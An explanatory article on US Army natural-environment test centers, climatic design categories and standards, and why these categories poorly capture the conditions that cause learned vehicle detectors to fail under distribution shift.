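# Natural-environment test centers and field campaigns for military perception systems

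## Why armies test in real climates, and what learned perception adds

Armies test vehicles, weapons, radios and cameras outdoors in deserts, arctic cold and jungle before issuing them to troops. These are called natural-environment tests. The US Army has permanent test centers for them in Arizona, Alaska and Panama. Armies and research groups also run field campaigns, which are planned periods of testing or data collection at one or more outdoor sites. The main alternative to outdoor testing is the climatic chamber, a sealed room in which engineers set the temperature and humidity.

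For most of its history, military testing in real climates checked whether a machine would keep working, such as whether the engine would start and the seals would hold. Some newer equipment also contains software that has learned from example images to detect vehicles, people or passable ground. This software can fail even when all the hardware works, because the scene looks different from the examples. Test methods developed for heat and cold are therefore only partly suited to it.

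### Chambers and open air

A test chamber can repeat one stress exactly. Engineers put a radio in the chamber, cool the air to −46 °C, wait until the radio is as cold as the air, and switch it on. If it fails, they can replace a part and apply the same cold again the next morning, in any season. Since nothing else has changed, they can attribute the failure to the cold. In the United States these tests follow MIL-STD-810, a military standard that grew from 66 pages in 1962 to 540 in its 2000 edition.

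The history of the humidity test in MIL-STD-810 shows how hard it is to reproduce a climate in a chamber. *Treatise Helps Users Interpret and Apply MIL-STD-810*, a 2005 article in the Journal of the IEST, traces that history through the recollections of Herbert Egbert, an engineer who worked on three editions of the standard. The 1962 test repeated a 24-hour cycle ten times, warming the air for two hours, holding it for six and cooling it for sixteen, with a peak of 71 °C at 95 percent relative humidity. Later editors thought those values unrealistic, and people increasingly complained that firms were designing equipment to pass the test rather than survive the weather. In 1983 the editors added cycles that imitated natural ones. A tropical rainy season lasts about six months, so a faithful chamber test would too, and it would still leave out mold, insects and animals. The editors therefore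 shortened the durations, arbitrarily by Egbert's own account. The shortened cycles did not stress equipment enough, and the 2000 edition dropped them.

Outdoors, the stresses occur together, and people have to work in them. *Man and Materiel in the Cold Regions* (1978), a handbook from the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center at Fort Greely, Alaska, describes systems that passed cold-chamber tests and then failed in the field. Developers had connected the cables while the chamber was still warm, so nobody had to bend them after they stiffened in the cold. Soldiers setting up the same system outdoors did have to bend the stiff cables, with quite different results. The handbook also attributes more ruined engines to towing vehicles to start them than to low temperature itself, and that failure depends on what the crew does as well as on the cold.

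The staff added that no reliable data linked chamber results to performance in the field, and that chamber runs often lasted less than 48 hours. Their business was outdoor testing, so they had an interest in the conclusion, and they described individual cases without giving failure counts. The cable story is still persuasive because its mechanism is easy to understand.

The argument for desert testing is much the same. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Desert Environmental Test of General Supplies and Equipment* (1972) argues for field tests because it is difficult or impossible to reproduce all the desert's stresses at once in a laboratory. Its procedure for supplies deliberately combines them. Crates travel at least 150 miles on paved roads and 450 on secondary roads. They then sit in a storage area until they accumulate 9,300 degree-hours above 90 °F (32 °C), where one degree-hour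 is one hour at one degree above that temperature. At Yuma, in the Arizona desert, this takes 40 to 60 days in June and July. During storage, at least 120 vehicles drive past on the upwind side, preferably on a dirt road.

Testers have less control over conditions in real climates. When a crate fails after two months of heat, dust and jolting, the cause may be any of these or several together. Testers recover some control by keeping comparison items and taking many measurements. *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) describes vehicles that run over washboard surfaces and slopes of up to about 30 percent while evaluators collect dozens of channels of data, so that they can trace an anomaly to the exact place and terrain where it appeared. Even with this data, they cannot repeat a test under exactly the same natural conditions.

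So testers want both chamber and natural testing, usually with the chamber first. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command recommended that an item show a reasonable chance of success under hot, dry laboratory conditions before anyone paid to send it to the desert. Egbert, quoted in the Journal of the IEST, held that natural testing had found numerous critical problems that laboratories had missed, and that surviving both kinds of test gives "reasonable confidence" about an item's service life.

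### Developmental and operational testing

Defense ministries also divide tests by purpose. Roughly speaking, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, and engineers run it while they can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines the purpose somewhat more broadly, as characterizing performance and risk and informing the engineers and managers who have to act on the results.

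Operational testing checks whether the system works for the troops who will use it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the governing US instruction, defines operational effectiveness as a property of "the unit equipped with the system", not of the system alone. Suitability is the degree to which forces can field and sustain the system, given its repair and training needs and the effects of the natural environment on it. The instruction requires trained operators to use equipment representative of production models across the full range of natural environments, including extreme conditions that matter to operations. An agency independent of the developer runs the test.

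An electrical cable may carry its rated current at −46 °C and so meet its specification, but if soldiers in arctic mittens cannot connect it, the unit still has no power.

In the usual order, described in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guide, developmental testing comes before the decision to begin low-rate production, and operational testing comes before the decision to produce at full rate. The boundary between the two is not strict. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), for example, planners bring real operators into some developmental tests, in a controlled setting, to find problems before operational testing. A natural-environment test can serve either purpose. Engineers measuring a cooling system at Yuma are doing developmental work, while a platoon using the finished vehicle there may be doing operational work.

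### Learned perception and distribution shift

Learned perception is software that detects, classifies or maps what sensors record, using a model trained on examples. In an older program, a programmer might have written a rule to report any hot patch of a certain size against a cooler background. To make a vehicle detector with machine learning, developers instead collect thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle. The model predicts where the boxes belong, and a training program compares each prediction with the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can place boxes on images that nobody has labeled.

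However, the model has no built-in definition of a vehicle, so it learns whatever patterns in the training images went along with the boxes. These may include the outline of a hull, but they may equally include dark wheels, a shadow underneath or the tan ground on which most of the vehicles stood. Vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that these generally have no straightforward interpretation, so an engineer cannot find a misleading pattern by reading through them.

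Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data that the model meets in use. The shift may be one of proportion. Take a detector's recall, which is the share of the vehicles really present that it finds, and suppose (the figures are invented) that it finds 95 percent of bare vehicles and 40 percent of snow-covered ones. Its overall recall is the average of those two rates, weighted by how often each kind appears:

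overall recall = (share bare × 0.95) + (share snow-covered × 0.40)

The model's overall score is about 94 percent on a test set in which 2 percent of the vehicles have snow on them, but about 57 percent in a northern winter in which 70 percent do. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of vehicles with snow, and a single overall score doesn't show how much the result depends on that share.

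The shift can also introduce something entirely new. If the training and test images contain no snow-covered vehicles, the developers have no figure for them to put into the sum. Testers call such examples out-of-distribution. The usual practice of scoring the model on images held back from the same collection does not help, because those images came from the same places and seasons as the rest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) addresses this for operational tests of AI by requiring an independent test dataset that the developers never receive. The dataset must contain new kinds of examples alongside familiar ones so that testers can see how the model performs as environmental conditions change, but someone still has to think of those conditions and record them in the field.

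### A camera in deep cold

Suppose an army buys a camera with a built-in vehicle detector for use in the far north. Engineers first test it in a chamber at −46 °C, and they can reasonably expect it to pass. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center noted in 1978 that many kinds of electronic equipment fail less often in cold than in heat, which makes them harder to cool, and that semiconductor devices in well-designed circuits work satisfactorily at low temperatures. If the camera starts and delivers a sharp picture, its hardware has passed.

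The army then takes the system to Alaska, where a truck has stood in a clearing overnight while snow fell. Snow lies on the hood and cab, has drifted over the wheels, and fills the dark gap under the chassis. The camera records the scene accurately, but the detector, trained on images from dry ranges in summer, misses the truck. A technician who checks the voltages, lens and focus will find no fault, because the failure comes from the difference between this image and the training images.

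The example is hypothetical, but cold regions do change scenes this much. According to the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center, heavy snow can hide trails, tracks and the outlines of small lakes. In a whiteout, the overcast sky and the snow merge until a person can no longer see the horizon or bumps and dips in the ground.

The temperature in this example hardly matters either. Snow can bury a truck at −3 °C, which no hardware engineer would call severe, and cooling the camera to −60 °C in a chamber would not reproduce the problem.

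### Why the worst case does not cover the rest

Hardware engineers often treat passing a test at a severe temperature as evidence that equipment will work at milder ones. An engine oil that still flows at −54 °C, for example, will flow at −30 °C. This reasoning holds when conditions can be ranked on a single scale of severity and the chance of failure never falls as severity rises. The failure rate at the most severe condition is then an upper limit on the failure rate at every milder one, so one severe test can replace many milder ones.

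The Department of Defense guidebook provides part of the justification, though the department does not draw this inference itself. According to the guidebook, physical systems usually have a well-defined performance envelope, a set of limits on conditions and tasks within which their behavior changes smoothly and fairly slowly. Where behavior does change abruptly, as with aircraft near the speed of sound, engineers generally know where and why.

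For a learned model, the reasoning fails in two ways. First, environments can't be ranked by how hard they look to a model, because snow, sand and an October birch wood differ in kind rather than in severity. A detector trained heavily on arctic images may do well in an Alaskan January and then miss a truck in a muddy European field, where conditions would not strain any hardware. Good arctic results therefore don't limit how badly the detector could do elsewhere.

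A learned model's performance may not change smoothly even along a single scale, such as the height of the sun. The Department of Defense cautions that, for many common techniques, small changes in input can produce sudden large changes in output, and regions of unacceptable performance can be scattered among the acceptable ones instead of lying at the edges. In most cases no theory predicts where they are. This undermines a standard way to reduce the number of tests, in which engineers test at chosen points and interpolate between them. The department advises using such methods to measure average performance where possible, and searching separately for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next test.

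Hardware, like learned perception, can fail because of a combination of conditions. The stiff cable became a problem only when someone had to handle it in the cold, and the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command warned that desert factors can interact to affect equipment in unpredictable ways. The most extreme conditions are also not always the hardest on hardware. Air near freezing can hold far more water vapor than air at −45 °C, so a camera window may ice over on a damp, mild day and stay clear in deep cold. The rule that passing a severe test covers milder conditions only ever applied to one stress at a time, and the old argument for testing outdoors was that the rule did not cover combined stresses.

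The performance of learned perception is partly predictable. Thick fog, darkness and distance remove information from the image, so a detector will tend to get worse as these conditions do, whatever its training. Models also carry over much of what they learn to new scenes. Developers whose detector fails in snow can retrain it on snowy images, but they have no physical reason, like the one that lets an engineer trust the oil at −30 °C, to believe that the fix extends to frost, slush or the brown grass of early spring. The army with the Alaskan camera therefore needs to test the electronics on its coldest night and the detector on many days with ordinary temperatures.

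## How climatic categories divide the world, and what they omit for cameras

The US Army has long used climatic design types, which are classes of climate that equipment must be able to withstand, to choose the climates for outdoor tests. It defines them mainly by how temperature, humidity and sunlight change over a day. Those quantities strongly affect batteries, seals and lubricants, but they determine much less of what a camera records.

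### From Siple's team to Army Regulation 70-38

The categories go back to 1942, when the Quartermaster Corps, which supplied the Army, started an Environmental Protection Section under Major Paul Siple, a climatologist and Antarctic expert. *Applied Climatology Guidance for Development of Army Materiel for World Wide Use*, by Ryerson, Page and colleagues, traces the rules from his team onward. Siple recruited geologists, foresters, geographers and soil scientists as well as meteorologists. The team put instruments on test sites and wrote reports on climatic analogs, which are places with similar climates. In 1947 it produced MIL-STD-210, a military standard on climatic extremes.

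The Air Force took over MIL-STD-210 in 1953 for aircraft, and the Army wrote separate rules for ground equipment. The Army's 1952 regulation covered rain, snow loads, wind and blowing sand as well as temperature. A 1962 revision gave less weight to conditions other than temperature. In 1969, the first edition of Army Regulation 70-38 set out eight climatic design types, described mainly by temperature and how it varied over the day. Engineers could easily reproduce these conditions in a chamber, and Ryerson and colleagues call the change a move away from testing in natural conditions.

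The Army reissued the regulation in 1979 with small changes to the extreme temperatures. Major commands reviewed and rejected several later attempts to broaden it, so the 1979 text stayed in force until 2020. Cameras fell within its scope, since its list of covered equipment included optical equipment, with a rangefinder as the example (U.S. Army, 1979).

### The design types and the one-percent value

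The Department of Defense's *Global Climatic Data for Developing Military Products* (MIL-HDBK-310, 1997) gives the clearest public account of the categories. It replaced MIL-STD-210 and implements STANAG 2895, a NATO standardization agreement. The handbook divides the world's land into four types by temperature and adds a fifth for coasts and open sea.

| Land type | Defining temperatures | Main areas | Daily cycles |
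|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −31.7 °C and 43.3 °C | Most of the mid-latitudes; the humid tropics | 5 |
| Hot | 49 °C | Subtropical deserts | 2 |
| Cold | −45.6 °C | Most of Canada; parts of Alaska, Scandinavia, Russia and Mongolia | 1 |
| Severe cold | −51 °C | Central Greenland; northeastern Siberia | None, since temperature hardly changes over 24 hours |

All but the last row use one-percent values. A 31-day month has 744 hours, so if the air at some place reaches or exceeds 49 °C for an average of about seven of them, 49 °C is its one-percent value for that month. The desert peak lasts only a couple of hours a day, so seven hours amounts to a few afternoons. For cold, the one-percent value is the temperature that the air reaches or falls below for one percent of the month. The Department of Defense uses values from the most severe month at the harshest places in each type, excluding unusual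 sites such as mountaintops.

The severe cold category uses a 20-percent value because lower temperatures occur only in small areas. In the coldest parts of Siberia, the air is at or below −51 °C for about 149 hours of the worst month, so equipment built to that recommended value may face conditions beyond its design for a fifth of the month. The one-percent value there is −61 °C. For ammunition and other items that a single exposure could make dangerous, the Department of Defense recommends considering rarer extremes, such as the 53 °C that the hottest places reach about once in ten years.

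Planners chose these thresholds partly by judgment. In *Unusual Extremes and Diurnal Cycles of Desert Heat Loads*, Gringorten and Sissenwine (1970) worked out the desert cycle for the Air Force, assuming that equipment could acceptably be out of action one percent of the time. An earlier estimate of the one-percent value for Death Valley, California, was 123 °F, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff settled on 120 °F (49 °C).

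Gringorten and Sissenwine also needed a temperature for every other hour of the day, and they had almost no hourly records from Death Valley or the Sahara. They therefore borrowed the shape of the day from Yuma, using 20 July days from 1961 to 1968 on which the temperature there reached at least 111 °F, Yuma's own one-percent value. For each hour they calculated how far the air was below the peak, as a fraction of the daily range, and applied the fraction to Death Valley:

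temperature at a given hour = peak − (fraction for that hour × daily range)

At 8 a.m. the temperature was below the day's peak by 0.84 of the daily range. With a peak of 120 °F and a range of 29 °F, that gives about 96 °F, which was smoothed to 95 °F. The US military's chamber standard still lists 95 °F at 8 a.m. for its hot-dry cycle, and the rest of the cycle matches the smoothed values almost hour for hour.

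The method suits heat because very hot days at Yuma had similar hourly temperatures. The standard deviation on those 20 days was about 2.4 °F, compared with 4.4 °F for all of July. Two equally hot days can still produce quite different camera images if the air is clear on one and full of dust on the other.

### From climate data to a chamber setting

MIL-HDBK-310 contains climate data, and MIL-STD-810 contains test procedures. The Department of Defense warns against using the handbook's figures as test values without consulting MIL-STD-810 or similar test documents. It also presents the handbook as guidance only, so a contractor need not comply even if someone cites it as a requirement. The purchasing office has to choose a climate and an acceptable frequency, work out how the equipment will respond, and write the resulting criteria into the specification.

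Engineers testing a camera for a hot desert would use *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature*. In its hot-dry cycle, the open-air temperature rises from 32 °C at 6 a.m. to 49 °C at 4 p.m., while the air around equipment stored in the sun can reach 71 °C. The engineers might expose the camera to the storage cycle, let it return to room conditions and check that it works, then operate it through the open-air cycle. For slow aging under years of heat, the method directs testers to the natural environment.

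Neither document describes a complete scene. Unless otherwise noted in a table, the handbook's values for different elements do not occur at the same time or place. An engineer can look up extreme rainfall and extreme wind separately, but cannot infer how often a camera would face both. The handbook's contents include hail, ozone and ice accretion, but have no separate entries for fog, visibility, sun angle or ground cover.

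### The 2008 draft and the 2020 regulation

In December 2008 the Army completed a draft that would have changed the basis of the categories. Ryerson and colleagues argue that daily cycles do not adequately describe any real place, and that equipment had recently failed from the combined effects of atmosphere and terrain. They also think the 1979 regulation reflected Cold War plans for fighting in Europe. They do not count or identify the failures, and the Yuma office that coordinates natural-environment testing funded their paper. Their general complaint is still easy to check against the handbook, whose basic type covers both a German wood in winter and a rainforest in the Congo, although separate daily cycles distinguish their humidity and temperature.

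The draft begins with four global environments: polar, humid temperate, humid tropical and dry. It divides them into 19 operating environments, 15 of which closely match ecological regions mapped by the geographer Robert Bailey. The other four are mountains, coasts, hot and humid coastal deserts, and the sea. Bailey's regions derive largely from climate classifications by Wladimir Köppen and Glenn Trewartha. When Köppen developed his, few places had long weather records, so he used vegetation as a substitute for climate data. The scheme is therefore more useful for cameras than a temperature map, because vegetation fills much of an outdoor image.

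The draft describes 22 factors of atmosphere, terrain and biology for each operating environment. For tundra, it gives five-percent extreme temperatures of −53 °C and 29 °C. On average, tundra has 643 mm of snow a year, 32 days of fog, ice fog or whiteout, and visibility of 13 miles. Water covers half the ground in summer, and ice covers half in winter. The potential for mud is high. The vegetation is "grass, sedges, brush", and insects and birds are abundant in season.

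A detector developer would learn much more from this entry than from a cold design temperature. Summer tundra is half water, so a detector trained only on snowy images would be poorly prepared for it. But the entry describes snow cover only as "persistent", with no dates, depth or pattern. It also doesn't specify how many of the 32 days are foggy and how many have a whiteout.

The current rule is the U.S. Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020), the third main edition of Army Regulation 70-38. Its title no longer includes the words "Extreme Climatic Conditions." Its statement of purpose describes a global framework of operational environments, along with analogs "defined by climate and terrain factors" that allow direct comparison between areas of the world. The framework, the analogs and the attention to terrain were therefore kept from the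 draft. The statement does not include biological factors as a group, the 19 environments, the count of 22 or a risk matrix. Those details come from the draft, which alone does not establish them as current requirements.

An environmental analog is a test site whose climate, terrain and vegetation resemble those of a place where forces may operate. Analogs matter because an army can rarely test in the country where it expects to fight. *Natural Environments for Testing and Training: Developing Geographic Analogs for an Expeditionary Army* uses the same global framework to compare operating areas with US Army installations. For this purpose, McDonald, Bacon and colleagues (2009) made 15 world maps, including maps of landforms, dust, permafrost and land cover, in *Global Physiographic and Climatic Maps to Support Revision of Environmental Testing Guidelines*. They advise against using maps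 at that scale for detailed or site-specific work, and planned closer studies of individual test sites. That work was still going on when Gilbert (2024), in *YPG partners to conduct environmental research at all three test sites*, described Yuma Proving Ground's need for scientific evidence relating its test centers to extreme environments elsewhere.

### The risk matrix, worked for a detector

The draft includes a method for deciding which factors to test. Planners rate how likely each factor is in each global environment from 1 to 5, where 5 means that an extreme value is nearly certain to occur for prolonged periods. They also rate the equipment class's vulnerability to that factor from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings. A product of 20 to 25 means a high probability of problems, 12 to 19 a medium probability, and 1 to 11 a low probability.

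Ryerson and colleagues use small arms as an example. In dry regions, sand has a likelihood of 5 and small arms have a vulnerability to it of 4, which multiply to a risk of 20, or high. Fog hardly affects a rifle and scores 3 at most. The printed matrix gives mud and surface water a score of 8 in polar and dry regions, although the ratings multiply to 10. Both scores are low, so the error changes no decision.

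The table below applies the method to a detector that uses an ordinary daylight camera. The likelihoods come from the draft. The vulnerability ratings are illustrative and do not come from any test.

| Factor | Illustrative vulnerability | Polar | Humid temperate | Dry | Humid tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rain | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Falling snow, freezing rain, hail | 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
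| Fog, ice fog, whiteout | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Solar radiation | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Dust | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| Surface snow and ice | 5 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Dense vegetation | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 25 |

Some of the matrix's risk scores are sensible. The score for low temperature in polar regions drops from 20, a high risk, for small arms to 5 for the detector, while the score for snow on the ground rises to 25. Based on the matrix, the detector would be tested in the Arctic for snow, the desert for dust and the jungle for vegetation.

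The temperate column is less convincing. Seven of its eight factors are medium and none is high, because the draft gives no factor in that environment a likelihood of 5. Yet temperate land can have snow, fog, mud, full foliage and bare branches in one year, and a detector has to cope with all of them. Ryerson and colleagues note that several medium risks may combine into a high one, but give no rule for combining them. Small differences of opinion can also change a factor's band. Raising the vulnerability to falling snow from 4 to 5 would move that factor's temperate score from 16 to 20, and so from medium to high.

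The likelihood of fog never exceeds 3 in any of the four environments, so its risk score can't exceed 15. Even if fog blinded a camera completely, the risk would be rated only medium. The likelihood scale gives higher scores to conditions that are extreme and prolonged. This makes sense for corrosion or heat damage, but a camera can miss a truck during ten minutes of fog.

The vulnerability ratings are also a problem for learned perception because planners often base them on how similar equipment has performed. A new rifle probably handles sand much like the old one, but retraining can change a detector's weaknesses even when the camera stays the same. The ratings would need new evidence after each retraining.

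### What the 22 factors change in an image

High and low air temperatures have little direct effect on a daylight image, although hot ground can make distant objects shimmer. A thermal camera, which records heat radiation, depends more on surface temperatures than on air temperature. The Department of Defense notes that on very hot days the ground is 15 to 30 °C hotter than the air at about 1.5 meters, where weather stations measure it. A tester therefore cannot tell from the design value of 49 °C how bright the ground will look to a thermal camera.

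Rain and falling snow add streaks and specks to the image, leave drops or ice on the camera window and hide distant objects. Water vapor absorbs some heat radiation, so thermal images lose contrast over long distances in moist air. This loss depends on the amount of vapor in the air, but the draft's three humidity factors are all for relative humidity. At the same relative humidity, air at 30 °C holds more than ten times as much water as air at −10 °C. MIL-HDBK-310 includes absolute humidity, which is closer to what a camera tester needs.

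Fog, ice fog and whiteout share one entry, although they can affect a vehicle detector in opposite ways. In fog, droplets scatter light between the camera and a truck, so the truck fades into gray. Ice crystals have much the same effect in ice fog. A whiteout hides the shape of the ground, but a dark truck nearby may stand out more clearly than usual. A vehicle detector could therefore do well in a whiteout while software that maps passable ground fails.

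Wind shakes the camera and the branches in front of it, and cools surfaces that the sun has warmed. Salt leaves a film on the camera's window. High elevation affects engines because the air is thin, but it changes the image mainly by reducing haze. Solar radiation changes the image far more, through brightness, glare and shadows.

The terrain factors mostly describe the background. Landforms determine how much of a vehicle is visible and from what angle. Rocks can resemble vehicles in outline, and after a sunny day they can appear bright in a thermal image, as vehicles do. Sand gives a plain, bright background, mud coats a vehicle and changes its color, and dust can hide it completely. Still water adds reflections. Frozen soil may look the same as unfrozen soil, although vehicles move quite differently on it. Snow and ice reverse the usual contrast, so a vehicle that is lighter than summer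 grass becomes darker than its surroundings.

The two biological factors are vegetation and other organisms, from fungi to large animals. Dense vegetation hides parts of vehicles and casts broken shadows over the rest. Fungus can grow on a lens, insects can land on it, and a detector may mistake the warm shape of a deer in a thermal image for a person.

Most of the 22 factors do affect images, but the draft selects and rates them for damage to equipment, so the recorded quantity is often the wrong one for a camera.

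### Conditions that the categories miss or describe too coarsely

Sun angle is the most obvious omission. In the desert cycle by Gringorten and Sissenwine, solar radiation is the total direct and scattered energy reaching a horizontal surface. A low sun in a clear sky and a high sun behind cloud can deliver the same energy, but the low sun casts long, hard shadows and the clouded sun casts almost none. Shadow length on level ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. At 64° north, the latitude of interior Alaska, the midwinter sun is only about 2.6° high at noon, and a truck 3 meters tall casts a shadow of about 66 meters. At Yuma on a midsummer noon, the same truck's shadow is about half a meter long. The risk matrix gives solar radiation its lowest likelihood in polar regions, where shadows are longest.

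Snow also changes with age. Fresh snow is bright and smooth, while old snow is darker, with ruts, dirt and refrozen crust. Melting snow leaves patches of bare ground that may be about the size and darkness of a vehicle. To account for the stress of repeated freezing on equipment, the Department of Defense recommends in the handbook allowing for a worst month in which the temperature crosses freezing on 20 days, as in the lowlands of central Germany. A camera tester could use the same figure to look for months in which snow is likely to be patchy.

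The draft records vegetation by type, such as mixed deciduous forest, but not by leaf state. A deciduous wood has at least four leaf states (bare, budding, full and turning), and each hides a different share of a parked truck and gives it a different background. McDonald and colleagues criticized the older rules for neglecting seasonality and vegetation, and the draft covers vegetation more fully than its seasonal changes.

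None of the existing factors covers wet surfaces. MIL-HDBK-310 gives rainfall rates, but a road stays dark and reflective for some time after rain stops. Falling drops and a wet road cause different problems for a detector, and a tester who records only rainfall will log conditions as dry while the road is still wet.

Thermal crossover affects cameras that record heat. It is the time of day when a target and its background are about equally warm, so that the contrast between them nearly disappears. It happens because metal and soil warm and cool at different rates. Take an invented case in which a parked truck and the ground both average 20 °C over a day. The truck's surface varies by 12 °C either side of the average and peaks at 2 p.m., while the ground varies by 8 °C and peaks at 4 p.m. If both follow smooth waves, and *t* is the hour on a 24-hour clock, then

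truck minus ground = 12 cos(15° × (*t* − 14)) − 8 cos(15° × (*t* − 16))

The truck and the ground are the same temperature at about 5:30 in the morning and 5:30 in the evening. Late in the morning the truck is about 6.5 °C warmer than the ground, and late at night it is colder by the same amount, so a truck that looked bright at noon looks dark at midnight. Around each of these 5:30 times, the difference stays below 1 °C for about 70 minutes. Testers who worked only from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. would miss both periods.

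Real crossings vary with cloud, wind, paint and engine heat, so they cannot be predicted from an hourly list of air temperatures. The Department of Defense lists most of the factors such a prediction would need, including sunlight reflected from the ground, heat lost to a cold sky and cooling by wind, but it treats them as influences on how hot equipment gets.

Finally, the categories describe nature, but armies often fight among buildings. The 22 factors include no houses, fences, power lines, plowed fields or wrecked vehicles. Ryerson and colleagues do count dust from military traffic, but they don't explicitly include airborne pollutants. Two deserts can therefore be good analogs in climate and soil even if one has mud-brick villages and the other has trailers and steel sheds. A detector that has learned to ignore the sheds may still mistake a mud-brick wall for a vehicle.

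### Reasons to keep the categories

The design types are still worth keeping because the camera's hardware has to survive heat and cold, and its window has to stay clear. STANAG 2895 also provides a common set of climatic conditions that NATO members can use, and a program that invented its own would make its results harder for allies to compare. The categories come with world maps, so a planner can find the type for a possible area of operations and look for a test site of the same type.

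Climatic categories also fit into procurement. The U.S. Army applies the 2020 regulation to its regular, Guard and Reserve forces, and to equipment from other services when the Army approves the requirements, holds the budget and is the user. Requirement writers must consider the natural environment early, while changes are still inexpensive. A purchasing office can put "operate at 49 °C" into a contract and check it. "Operate in patchy snow" is closer to what a detector needs, but the buyer and supplier could disagree over what counts as patchy.

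Categories based purely on appearance would be hard to define, because there is no agreed list of the visual conditions that matter to learned perception, and those conditions may differ from one model to the next. Climate categories stay the same when the software changes, so testers can compare this year's detector with last year's in the same environment.

The practical approach is to use the categories to choose places and a separate list to choose dates and hours at each place. The list would cover sun angle, snow condition, leaf state, surface wetness, nearby buildings and vehicles, and, for thermal cameras, the temperature difference between target and ground. It belongs in the test plan rather than the regulation because a test team can add a condition such as wet leaves as soon as it causes a detector to fail, whereas the Army took 41 years to replace the regulation's 1979 edition.

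## The desert, arctic and tropical test centers and how they run a test

The US Army's three natural-environment test centers all belong to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Yuma Test Center covers the desert, the Arctic Regions Test Center at Fort Greely, Alaska, covers the cold, and the Tropic Regions Test Center works mainly in the jungles of Panama and Suriname. Most of their courses and instruments serve the older purpose of testing whether a machine will keep working.

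### Yuma Test Center

Yuma is hot and dry. Its range covers more than 1,300 square miles, an area larger than Rhode Island, according to the U.S. Army's *Wide open spaces protect U.S Army Yuma Proving Ground’s mission*. Crews can therefore fire long-range artillery safely, and they shoot hundreds of thousands of rounds a year. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, a page for job applicants, lists 360 flying days a year.

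Vehicles can use about 200 miles of surveyed road courses, from asphalt to desert washboard. Schauer also describes a basin for fording and a dust course that the staff till to make it as dusty as possible. On a tracked vehicle, sensors record the movement and temperature of each road arm, the lever that connects a wheel to the hull.

Yuma's clear air suits aircraft but makes it a poor place to test detectors in fog, rain or snow. A detector could perform well there all year without being tested in any of them. The dust course is more useful because testers can produce dust on the day they want it. They use the course to check whether dust gets into the machinery, but they could also drive a camera through it and measure how much dust it takes to hide a target.

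### Fort Greely and its changes of name

After the Second World War, the Army sent two task forces, Frigid and Williwaw, to test equipment in Alaska during the winters of 1946 and 1947. A permanent center followed at what became Fort Greely. On July 1, 1976, the Army renamed it from the Arctic Test Center to the Cold Regions Test Center at its commander's request. The word "Arctic" suggested ice caps and trackless wastes, but Fort Greely has neither, and its weather was more like that of northern Europe, Siberia and most mountain regions.

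In the spring of 2024 the Army renamed its Cold Regions Test Center the Arctic Regions Test Center, restoring "arctic" to the name. Schauer (2024) still used the old name on April 15 but had switched to the new one by May 14, in *Arctic Regions Test Center test officer excels with the rugged professionals*. Schauer (2024) explained in *New commander takes reins at U.S. Army Arctic Regions Test Center* that the change was meant to emphasize the extreme conditions. The center's technical director, Jeff Lipscomb, had made the case a few months earlier in Henderson (2023), *YPG Command Team visits Cold Regions Test Center*. He said that someone from south Texas may think 40 °F (4 °C) is cold, whereas his staff start at about −32 °C.

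Terrain, the subject of the 1976 argument, matters more to a camera than temperature, the subject of the 2024 argument. Interior Alaska is mostly spruce and birch forest, rivers and hills, so a detector that works at the Arctic Regions Test Center has not necessarily been tested on anything like open tundra or sea ice.

The center's ranges grew to 670,000 acres, or about 1,050 square miles. *Arctic Regions Test Center automotive test track tests* (Schauer, 2025) describes the center's 3.2-mile paved oval, which has an ice pad in the middle. The center also has slopes of up to 60 percent and machines to make snow and dry the track. Commercial carmakers have used the track since 2004 and pay the full cost. An archived page from the Cold Regions Test Center also lists ranges for sensor tests and for smoke and other obscurants.

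Test officers depend heavily on local forecasts. *Telling the ATEC Story* (Gibson, 2026) profiles a meteorologist at the fort who launches weather balloons, collects data from towers and forecasts for the small surrounding areas where the weather differs from the region's. The nearest town gets only about three hours of daylight in midwinter, and temperatures can fall to −51 °C.

Arctic conditions change what sensors record. The U.S. Army Developmental Test Command's *Cold Regions Environmental Considerations* (2009) lists whiteout, a low sun, and layers of warm air over cold air that make distant objects look closer and higher than they are. Snow and frozen ground also alter how targets look in infrared. Ice fog forms naturally at about −40 °C, but exhaust can produce it at somewhat higher temperatures, so support vehicles parked in the wrong place can fog the test range.

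### The tropical sites

The Army began testing materials for tropical corrosion in the late 1930s, and in the early 1950s it chose the Panama Canal Zone as its tropical site. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Tropic Environmental Considerations* (1972) describes two different climates within a strip about 55 miles long. The Atlantic side generally got more than 95 inches of rain a year and had dense, mostly evergreen forest. The Pacific coast got less than 70 inches, and its more open forest let in enough light for a tangled undergrowth. The wet season lasted about eight months and the dry season four.

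The forest also varied over short distances. On one range, canopy cover varied from 40 to 100 percent within a small area, and the undergrowth ranged from almost nothing to impenetrable. In another area, about a third of the canopy tree species could lose their leaves in a dry season. The command therefore told testers to describe the vegetation in detail whenever it might affect a result, so that later tests could use botanically similar sites. The command had parachute drops, radio and fields of fire in mind, but the advice applies equally to cameras, because vegetation affects how much of a vehicle a camera can see.

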